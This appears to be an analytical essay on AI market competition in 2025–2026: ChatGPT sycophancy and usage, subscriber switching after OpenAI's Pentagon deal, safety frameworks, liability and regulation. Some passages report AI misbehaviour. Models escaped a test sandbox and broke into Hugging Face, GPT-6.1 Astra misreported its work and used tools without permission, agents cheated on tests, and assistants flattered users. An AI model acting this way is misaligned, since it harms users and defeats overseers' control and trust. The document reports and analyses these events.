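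ChatGPT grew fastest in the period that includes its most flattering versions, but flattery probably wasn't the main reason. In the spring of 2025, people rushed to try a new image generator that could turn their photos into pictures in the style of the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki. Fortune (2025) reported in mid-April that Altman had suggested the number of users had doubled in a few weeks. GG also came out that spring, in late March, so nobody outside OpenAI can separate its effect from that of the image generator.

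The slowdown in ChatGPT use after GPT-5's release is the best evidence that making ChatGPT less flattering hurt OpenAI. Americans spent an average of 28 minutes a day in the app on July 30, 2025, but only 20.5 minutes by late October, according to the analytics company Apptopia. Grant reports in *ChatGPT slowdown; maybe they should have deployed a Vibe Nano Banana?* that the fall was steepest among Gen Z, from 31 minutes to 18. Worldwide daily use stopped growing in early September.

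The timing only partly fits GPT-5 as the cause. Use by people over 45 fell sharply from September 25, about seven weeks after the model came out, and it is hard to see why they would have reacted to its personality so late. In the meantime, Google released Nano Banana, an image generator that briefly took Gemini past ChatGPT to the top of the app store, and Meta introduced an AI video feature called Vibes. Grant also notes in *ChatGPT hits a soft patch* that growth had paused for a month the previous winter, when GPT-4o was still the default, and then resumed.

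Competition from Gemini doesn't explain the whole decline. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported from the same data that time in the ChatGPT app and visits per user were already falling before Gemini's rise in September. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT’s mobile app is seeing slowing download growth and daily use* (2025) mentions the less sycophantic models as a possible cause, along with competition from Gemini.

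But TechCrunch also reports that churn, the rate at which users abandon the app, had fallen in the United States. If many people had left because GPT-5 was cold, churn should have risen. Churn may have fallen partly because fewer new users were trying ChatGPT and giving up, which would hide some departures by regular users. The figures fit best with people staying but opening the app less often. Less frequent use cost OpenAI little while it relied on flat monthly fees, but it mattered more once the company began testing ads in February 2026.

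OpenAI also lost ground to its rivals for reasons that had little to do with ChatGPT's personality. ChatGPT's share of the AI app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, Fortune (2026) reported from Apptopia's data. Its weekly users roughly doubled over about the same period, so its rivals were growing even faster. One in five AI users now had several apps, and people who add Gemini to their phone reduce ChatGPT's share even if they keep using ChatGPT. In business, OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained customers in coding, where few buyers would choose a model because it flatters them.

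Subscriber losses were still a challenge for OpenAI in April 2026, according to Bloomberg, but there is no public breakdown of why people cancelled. Some may have wanted GPT-4o back, while others may have wanted better code or decided that the free version was enough.

ChatGPT later recovered without GPT-4o as its main model. The Decoder reported that in February 2026, days before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month. If he meant weekly users, that pace can't have lasted, because ChatGPT would have gone from 800 million to more than 2 billion by December. It did gain about 400 million weekly users in the eleven months after January. Removing its best-loved flattering model didn't stop its growth, although better models and friendlier settings may have made up for some losses.

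### The 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI's written rules now describe the problem more fully. On October 29, 2026, it published a new Model Spec organised around five values, including honesty and human agency, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant that cultivated influence over its users would violate that principle even if it told them only the truth.

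The new Spec also says that a model shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". One example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it should leave the decision to them. The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had tended to fuel such anger.

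KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules at the same time, and that style should now depend more on users' preferences. This continues the approach of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, in which users choose the tone and OpenAI tries to keep the advice honest. Tone and honesty are hard to separate in practice, because a user who asks for an encouraging assistant may be asking for kinder wording or for fewer objections to the bakery.

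The rules are weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves. The Model Spec in force in April 2025 also discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI released HH anyway because its test results were good. OpenAI admits that its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version of the spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

Outsiders would need regular measurements to tell whether ChatGPT has become less flattering since then, and OpenAI does not appear to publish any that cover every model from GPT-4o to the present. It also has not updated its 2025 estimate of how many users are emotionally attached to ChatGPT. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media gave the product that rating in October 2026 after it failed in five areas. But that is an overall judgement of a version for teenagers,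 so it can't be compared with the 0.15% estimate or with the tests of GPT-5 a year earlier.

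## Have customers changed provider over safety or ethics?

ChatGPT users complained loudly when OpenAI changed the chatbot's personality, but complaints do a company little harm unless people also leave. The best evidence on whether people leave over principle comes from February 2026, when OpenAI signed a Pentagon deal that Anthropic had refused on ethical grounds. Safety here mostly means protecting people other than the user, for example from mass surveillance or fake sexual images.

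### How easily customers move

Paying customers often leave AI providers. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used US card payments to follow subscribers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI from January 2021 to April 2026. Annual retention ranged from 20% to 45% across the providers, equivalent to losing 6% to 13% of subscribers every month if they left at a steady rate. The median business software company kept 91% of its revenue from existing customers in 2025, according to *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026), although businesses and consumers are not directly comparable.

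*Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) used data on 174 million consumers. Its main analysis included only months in which a person made at least 20 card transactions, which left 82 million people. In April 2026, 2.9% of them paid for at least one of the four providers' services; 2.4% paid for OpenAI's and 0.5% for Anthropic's. Nearly all subscribers were on plans costing $30 a month or less.

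Switching rose around major model releases. Egan and colleagues also estimate that customers are very sensitive to price, care much less about which provider they use than about having AI at all, and increasingly treat the services as substitutes. The economic models in which users readily leave for a better product therefore seem roughly right for subscribers. Someone who objects to a provider's conduct also gives up little by leaving. But so many people leave anyway that a small boycott would be hard to detect, and card payments do not show why anyone cancelled.

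Other data show more loyalty. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*, which uses emailed receipts, found that 80.4% of people who paid only for ChatGPT in December 2025 were still paying for it six months later. At that rate, about 65% would remain after a year, but YipitData can miss cancellations because it counts some subscriptions as active for up to 400 days unless it sees a cancellation. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports that PNC Bank's customer data also suggest AI subscriptions are "getting stickier".

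Developers seem to switch providers even more freely than consumers do. OpenRouter gives them access to many companies' models through one account, so switching takes almost no work. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 6% to 13% of accounts that began using one of five leading providers on OpenRouter were still using it in the twelfth week.

A provider can gain users without taking them from a competitor. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found that every major model launch it tracked coincided with growth in the whole market, and that Claude's user base grew when OpenAI released a model. Both can happen even if subscribers tend to switch providers around launches, because a launch also attracts people who had not been using AI.

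ChatGPT's market share fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026, according to figures from the app analytics company Sensor Tower cited in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). That was the month after the Pentagon deal, but *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) names Gemini as the main challenger, and Google had no part in the dispute. Market share estimates also depend heavily on what an analyst counts. In a paper published the same month, Cohen and colleagues put ChatGPT at around 79% and Claude below 1%.

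### The weekend of the Pentagon deal

In late January 2026, the press began to report a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of Claude. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous operations or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, which could deter other customers, and Dario Amodei publicly stood by the refusal on February 26. The Pentagon then applied the label, but a federal judge temporarily blocked it a month later, according to BusinessGhana's *Claude subscriptions are rising*, a repost of a TechCrunch article.

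OpenAI announced its own deal on Friday, February 27. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described it as effectively replacing Anthropic with ChatGPT in classified settings.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports Sensor Tower estimates that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from Friday to Saturday. From Saturday to Tuesday, uninstalls averaged three times the rate of the previous 30 days, which over four days adds up to about eight extra days' worth of ordinary uninstalls. Lee does not give the number of people involved, and someone who deletes the app may still use the website or keep paying.

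The table shows how much each measure changed from the day before:

| US measure | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday | +37% | +14% |
| Downloads, Saturday | +51% | −13% |
| Daily app users, Saturday | +5% | −13% |
| Daily app users, Sunday | +8% | −5% |

Claude's downloads doubled in two days. The app took first place in Apple's US app store on Saturday, and on Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

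The table overstates ChatGPT's losses. Most of the 13% fall on Saturday was probably the usual weekend lull, since ChatGPT's daily users were only 2% below the previous week's level. Claude's daily users grew by about 27% from Friday to Sunday, including a 12% rise on Friday, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger than Claude's. If the ratio was similar in the United States, ChatGPT lost less than 0.5% of its audience to Claude, even if all of Claude's new users came from ChatGPT.

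The dispute is still the most likely cause of the jump. Gemini's downloads rose by only 9% over the same period, so AI apps in general did not see a similar increase. Some people may have tried Claude because it was in the news. But publicity for Claude does not explain why people deleted ChatGPT, or why ChatGPT's one-star reviews increased by 775% on Saturday and passed 5,000 on Monday. Those people were probably expressing disapproval.

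It is less clear what Claude's new users disapproved of. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute, who praised Anthropic for standing up to the government. Some users may have cared about autonomous weapons or surveillance, while others may have wanted to support a company that the Trump administration was punishing. The second motive would not help a provider whose safety measures have nothing to do with the government.

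After OpenAI accepted the Pentagon contract, Sam Altman wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and announced plans to amend it to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. Altman also called the government's decision to shut out Anthropic a very bad one. OpenAI may have been reacting to its employees, the press or legal advice as much as to lost users. If lost users did play a part, the boycott helped change OpenAI's conduct even though it was too small to affect the company's income.

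### What else was selling Claude

Claude was already gaining paying customers before the dispute. Frommer's *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI* reports card data from the company Consumer Edge in which spending on Claude turned upwards around the end of 2025, weeks before the first press reports about the Pentagon dispute. Claude ranked 124th in Apple's app store on January 28. By February 22, four days before Amodei's statement, it had climbed to somewhere in the twenties, judging by Lee's figures.

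Part of that climb followed Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials about the ads in ChatGPT. The Free Press Journal credits them with taking the Claude app into the top ten. The commercials also promoted a form of restraint by promising that Claude would never carry ads. People who subscribed after seeing them may have wanted an assistant that doesn't have to please advertisers, or may just have found the commercials funny.

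New products were another cause. TechCrunch reported that the programming tool Claude Code and the office tool Claude Cowork drove subscriptions, and Anthropic told TechCrunch that a feature allowing Claude to operate a computer brought another surge in late March. Only paying customers could use that feature. Lee mentions that Claude had also recently started letting people import the memory another assistant had built up about them, which made it easier for anyone who disliked OpenAI to switch.

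The amounts people spent fit the explanation that they chose Claude for the product itself. In March, the average paying Anthropic customer spent $63 and the average OpenAI customer $22, according to Frommer, who attributes the difference to expensive plans and charges for extra use. The $20 plan would be enough for someone subscribing to make a moral point. Most new subscribers did choose that plan, according to Indagari, a company that analyses card payments, so the heavy spending probably came from a minority who used Claude for demanding work.

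Indagari's data do not separate these causes. They show that new sign-ups rose fastest between the first reports of the dispute in late January and Amodei's statement on February 26, but the Super Bowl and the first weeks of the new office tool fell in the same period. The daily figures from the last weekend of February are better evidence that the dispute had an effect, because neither the commercials nor the products explain why so much changed in two days.

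### Two figures for Claude's growth

In late March, TechCrunch reported that paid Claude subscriptions had "more than doubled" since the start of the year. In June, it reported that the number of paying consumers had grown by about 75% since January. The two figures apparently describe different groups, because otherwise Claude would have lost subscribers during the spring, when Indagari's data show it gaining them.

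The figures come from different sources:

| Figure | Source | Who it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than doubled | An Anthropic spokesperson | Claude's paid subscriptions | Start of 2026 to late March |
| About 75% | Indagari | Paying customers among about 28 million US consumers | January to mid-May |

Some news reports, including The Free Press Journal's, mistakenly credited the doubling to the card data. Anthropic can count subscribers in every country, and growth may have been faster outside the United States. Indagari may also miss people who subscribe through an iPhone, since their card statement can show a payment to Apple. But its figure includes people who buy API access, who may not have a subscription.

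The 75% figure is the better guide to American consumers because it comes from outside the company and covers a longer period. Neither figure isolates the effect of the Pentagon dispute, since both start in January and include all the other reasons people bought Claude.

### How long the effect lasted

Visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April, then stayed between 947 million and 969 million a month from May to August, according to estimates by the analytics company Similarweb reported in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026). Traffic had not fallen by the summer, which suggests that most of the new visitors did not come out of curiosity or anger and then lose interest.

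Similarweb also found that the share of new Claude users still active after six months had risen from 25% to 45%. Its data ended in August, so the most recent users it could follow for six months would have joined in about February. People who joined around the time of the dispute therefore do not seem to have left unusually quickly, though more than half of new users were still gone within six months. The Next Web reported in June that ChatGPT kept new users better than Claude did, but that the gap was closing.

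Visits to Claude's site had risen to 1.3 billion by October, according to Voronoi's *Anthropic Claude Corporate Logins Up Another 14% in October* (2026). The increase came eight months after the dispute and followed a flat summer, so newer products are a more likely cause.

ChatGPT shows no lasting damage. Indagari found that it was still gaining paying subscribers rapidly in March, and the app passed a billion monthly users in May. According to Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, it had 50 million paying consumers in February. If 1% of them had cancelled in protest, OpenAI would have lost half a million subscribers and, at $20 each, about $10 million a month. But about 3 million people would have cancelled that month anyway, even at a monthly loss of 6%, the lowest rate that Egan and colleagues' retention figures imply.

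Of the 2,439 people in YipitData's receipt data who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025, 24.7% had kept only Claude by the end of June 2026, and 5.0% had kept only ChatGPT. This group clearly preferred Claude, but it was a small part of ChatGPT's business. If its members had stayed with ChatGPT at the same rate as other subscribers, ChatGPT would have kept about 190 more people out of the 43,000 in the sample. YipitData does not attribute the departures to any event, and many of these people may have preferred Claude for coding. The comparison also leaves out anyone who first subscribed to Claude in 2026, including those who did so because of the dispute.

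A new model had a far more visible effect on OpenAI. After a slow start to the year, its annualised revenue rose by 35% in less than a quarter, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6 in July, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Price can also matter a great deal. When *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users how they would respond to a 25% price increase, 20.3% said they would switch to a competitor and 14.5% said they would stop using AI tools. People often overstate how readily they would leave, but there is no sign that nearly a fifth of ChatGPT's subscribers left over the Pentagon.

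The dispute also did not make Claude the assistant that the general public trusts most. Zou surveyed people in June 2026, four months after the dispute made national headlines. Among those who knew of an assistant but did not use it, fewer placed Claude (41%) among their three most trusted than its larger rivals ChatGPT (54%) and Gemini (60%). Claude's reputation may have been even weaker before the dispute, but there is no earlier survey to compare.

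The Next Web suggests that a second clash, in June, also helped Claude. The US government's action forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its most powerful models, just after it had launched one. But Indagari's data end in mid-May, so they don't cover customers' reactions, and visits to Claude's website hardly changed between May and August.

### Military use is a poor test of flattery

People who moved to Claude in February 2026 had learned from the news that Anthropic had taken a stand on military use, refusing something that OpenAI had agreed to. To notice that an assistant had become more honest, they would have had to judge the quality of its answers. Their move is therefore not evidence about whether customers would change provider over sycophancy.

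Claude wrote the same emails and code whether or not the Pentagon could use it for surveillance, so this kind of safety had no alignment tax for ordinary customers. But reducing flattery changes what the assistant says to them, so customers who reward a company for refusing the Pentagon may still dislike it when its assistant refuses to take their side against a friend.

The dispute is better evidence about protections for third parties, but only those that make the news.

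### Grok after its image scandals

Customers might also leave a provider after a scandal. xAI's assistant, Grok, made sexualised images of real people without their consent. In Zou's survey, 19.9% of American AI users had used Grok in the past month, about the same share as had used Meta AI, and 1.8% used Grok as their main assistant.

The scandals did not make Grok unacceptable to most potential users, but the survey took place only once, so it cannot show whether usage had fallen. Grok's small share of main users is weak evidence that the scandals drove people away, because Meta AI's share was even smaller, at 0.6%. Among Grok's users, 18% paid for it themselves, compared with 25% for ChatGPT and 12% for Gemini.

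The lack of restrictions may even have attracted some users, since a scandal like this can drive some people away while making others aware of the feature. Separating these effects would require monthly data on Grok users from before and after the scandal, split between those who used the image generator and everyone else.

### Why businesses choose a provider

Independent surveys of why companies choose one provider over another seem scarce. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) surveyed business leaders months before the Pentagon dispute to assess whether the market would stay competitive. Most other evidence comes from what companies buy, which doesn't show why they chose it.

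Customers do not simply buy the cheapest model. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*, Anthropic earned more in July 2026 than any competitor from selling tokens, the units of text that providers charge for in API use, despite its higher prices. Buyers might pay extra for safety, but the simpler explanation is that Claude is good at work that companies value. In Zou's survey of individual users, Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, compared with an overall share of 7%.

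Price still affects which models companies choose. Willison cites July billing data from Ramp, which provides cards to 70,000 businesses. Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful generally available model, accounted for 8.0% of these businesses' spending on Anthropic's models, compared with 28.0% for the cheaper Opus 4.8. Willison thinks Fable's price made it less popular. The model was also only a month old and had been off the market for part of that time, so some businesses may not have had time to adopt it.

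Businesses also react more slowly than consumers because, as Willison notes, they tend to sign year-long contracts. A company that objected to OpenAI's deal in February might not have been free to leave until the following winter. Similarweb estimates that corporate logins to Claude rose by 14.1% in October 2026, which shows continued demand but not whether any of those customers came for ethical reasons.

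For some customers, Anthropic's stand was a reason to stay away. A supplier to the military has to consider whether using Claude could endanger its own contracts, whatever it thinks of autonomous weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-market prospectus warns that the government's actions and attitudes towards the company could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation. A single government department or defence contractor that sided against Anthropic could cancel a contract worth as much as thousands of the $20 subscriptions that consumers could buy to support its refusal.

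## What lets a provider hold back when its rivals do not?

Customers alone have seldom made restraint profitable, so a provider that holds back usually needs another reason to think it can afford to. It might expect its rivals to agree to hold back too, or careless companies to lose in court. In most of the companies' public commitments, safety means protecting society from catastrophes, while in most of the lawsuits it means protecting users.

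### Promises that depend on rivals

Twelve AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. Lawmakers increasingly include these frameworks in reporting requirements, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A company that writes a framework has to decide what it will do if a rival is less careful.

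In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

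Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to get help with an attack, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI would decide whether the condition was met, and it could argue that attackers would use the rival's model anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause at the time. OpenAI still relied on the same framework in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra had reached the framework's highest level of hacking ability.

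Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation. On February 24, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy without that promise. Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Customers do not seem to have minded, since the Pentagon dispute brought Claude a surge of new users that same week.

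Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close to one | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
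| All competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety | Yes, until it has done so |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table has no row for a careless competitor that matches or leads Anthropic, which is when holding back would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic writes that it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. But it fears that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

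These commitments may already apply. Anthropic ties "highly capable" to AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In a November 2026 update to its stock-market filing, it told investors that it had met that threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress. But the commitment in the first row would not bind Anthropic if OpenAI or Google was likely to reach the threshold soon.

OpenAI's clause lets the company lower its standards when rivals are careless. The second row of Anthropic's table requires Anthropic to raise its standards when rivals are careful. If every provider adopted Anthropic's version, a careful industry would stay careful, but a careless one would have no reason to change. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have the same problem at intermediate levels of danger, where each will slow down only if it expects the other to.

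Neither policy covers flattery. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, and Anthropic's policy is only about catastrophic risks.

### What OpenAI gave up by slowing down

OpenAI slowed down on its own in the summer of 2026. In July, its models escaped from an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

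Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in adding new safeguards. Park, on the news site Forkast, described a 20% "compute tax". If better methods doubled what a company could do with the same computers every six months, losing 20% of its computing power would set it back by less than two months. That delay could still matter when a new model can attract customers within weeks.

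In September, OpenAI went further and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before it was due. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. But it did worse than its predecessor on two aspects of alignment. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, judged it too unreliable to release. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

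Zeff calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. The case shows that competition doesn't always force a company to release what it has built, but OpenAI had unusually little to lose. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. It was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Because OpenAI was already turning customers away, it lost little by delaying a product that would attract more.

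Customers would also notice the faults. A programmer whose assistant falsely claims to have run a test will find out when the program crashes. OpenAI therefore had reason to be cautious, both to keep that customer and to avoid another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. Flattery is different because it can improve the results that a company uses to decide whether to release a model.

In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It released GPT-6.2 Astra that month, so shelving GPT-6.1 seems to have delayed it by weeks rather than by a model generation.

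### What Anthropic's investors can learn about the cost of safety

Anthropic's filing shows how expensive a long delay could be, though it gives no figure that outsiders could use for the cost of safety. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

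Anthropic does not have to pay for all of this computing at once, and its revenue grew by almost half in a single quarter. It could also use the computing for safety research or to serve existing models. But it made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A company that has promised to buy this much computing needs a steady supply of models that people will pay for, which makes a voluntary pause harder to afford.

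The filing also lists the government's attitude to Anthropic as a risk to the company's revenue, but a securities filing can support restraint as well. Companies are liable to investors for materially false statements in these filings, so a description of risk there is more credible than the same words in an advertisement. Rivals and regulators could also read what Anthropic told investors, that AI progress had reached its threshold.

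### Test results and inspectors inside the companies

Public tests could reward a careful provider by showing customers a difference they can't see for themselves. In the example of two providers whose users notice safety only some of the time, this would mean raising q. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. Some of the published results are:

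| Model | Provider | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A buyer could not have guessed this order from the companies' reputations. Anthropic, which has talked the most about safety, did not come first, and Google has models near both ends of the ranking. The model with the lowest rate came from OpenAI about two months after it shelved GPT-6.1 over similar behaviour. Holding back may therefore have helped OpenAI offer a more trustworthy product, but a provider can also train a model to do well on known tests without making it as honest elsewhere.

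Business customers are the most likely to use such results. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that large enterprises "already favor vendors that can demonstrate disciplined testing". This is an informed opinion rather than sales data, but the preference makes sense for a company that would bear the losses from an agent's faked work. Someone using a free assistant to talk about a divorce is much less likely to look up cheating rates.

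Independent assessors see more than public tests show. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

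In November, METR used its independence to say that an Anthropic risk report from August had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Competition therefore limited what the public could learn, even though Anthropic had invited outside inspectors.

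These arrangements may matter more to rivals than to customers. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which of its conditional commitments applies. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is well placed to confirm that each is keeping its commitments, if both let it publish enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such information makes it easier for firms to keep to a safe pace.

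Neither the cheating rates nor METR's November findings concern sycophancy or emotional dependence. A separate framework that OpenAI published to meet legal requirements is closer to these problems, because it covers "harmful manipulation". But that term might not cover an assistant telling users, one at a time, that they were right about a quarrel.

A sycophancy tracker is technically possible, since Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 models by sending them the same messages. It would be harder to interpret than a cheating tracker, because the ideal rate of cheating is zero, while people disagree about how much reassurance an assistant should give. Some customers might also use the ranking to find the most flattering assistant.

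### Making careless companies pay

If a company has to pay for the harm its assistant does, encouraging users to become attached to the assistant is less profitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a more flattering assistant earns $1 more a year from each of 100 million users, or $100 million. It also contributes to the death or serious injury of one user in a million, which is 100 people a year. If one in five wins a claim worth $5 million, the company pays $100 million and gains nothing from the flattery. If only one in ten wins, the company still gains $50 million.

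The chance of winning a lawsuit against a chatbot's provider depends partly on how courts classify the chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims over the suicide of her 14-year-old son against Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters. Families suing over ChatGPT still have to show that it contributed to the harm, which OpenAI disputes. Lawsuits are also better suited to a few severe harms than to many small ones. For example, a person whose assistant encouraged them to open a bakery is unlikely to sue if the bakery fails.

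Liability can also protect people who never used the product. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported. If such cases succeed, providers will have to pay for some of the harm to third parties that market prices do not reflect.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after facing lawsuits over the deaths of several users who were minors. Google had hired its founders in 2024, and in late 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which presumably drove away some of its keenest users. Either of these could have hurt the company as much as the lawsuits did, so the courts may not be what stopped it from profiting from users' attachment.

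In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to a court's approval. Investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion. The sale could frighten investors in other companion apps, but Character.AI says the service will keep running. The sale also illustrates a limit of liability. A company worth $32 million can't pay a judgment of either $50 million or $500 million, so it has little reason to fear the larger one more. The threat of lawsuits therefore restrains OpenAI and Google more than a small entrant with little to lose.

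### The same rules for everyone

A provider that interrupts long conversations to suggest a break may lose some of its users' time to a rival that doesn't. It has less to fear if every rival has to do the same. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and applies to operators of any size. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. People harmed by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000.

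An earlier version of the bill came closer to regulating how providers cultivate attachment. It would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed those provisions. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a broader rule that would bar providers from making emotional dependence a design goal. Such a rule is harder to enforce than a three-hour reminder requirement, because a retraining loop can produce an assistant that people depend on even if nobody intended it.

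Uniform rules also don't make it easier for a new company to enter the market by being less safe. They still have to cover the right companies, because a weak requirement that applies only to the last company in a supply chain can backfire.

Providers could try to agree on common limits themselves. Siddiqui reports that in September 2026 Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes him urging the industry to put egos and competition aside. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a joint standards body, according to 李's *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*, which cites The Information. Altman wanted the companies to begin without waiting for the US government, but thought global coordination would need governments.

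On November 30, OpenAI published a proposal for shared standards, *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each new level of capability before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or how a company would pass. Rivals are most likely to disagree about these details because they determine who has to slow down and for how long.

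A company outside the agreement could also take customers from those inside it, and competition law may restrict what rivals can agree on. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, OpenAI asked for government measures that "shift incentives" alongside collective action by the companies.

### Does a careful leader help?

People who think a safety-minded leader raises its rivals' safety standards can point to how widely Anthropic's procedures have spread. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, and twelve companies published frameworks after a summit in Seoul the next year. GovAI notes that such frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI announced its embedded assessors about a month after Anthropic did. OpenAI may have been responding to the Hugging Face break-in instead, but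 Anthropic's example would at least have made it harder for OpenAI to refuse embedded assessors.

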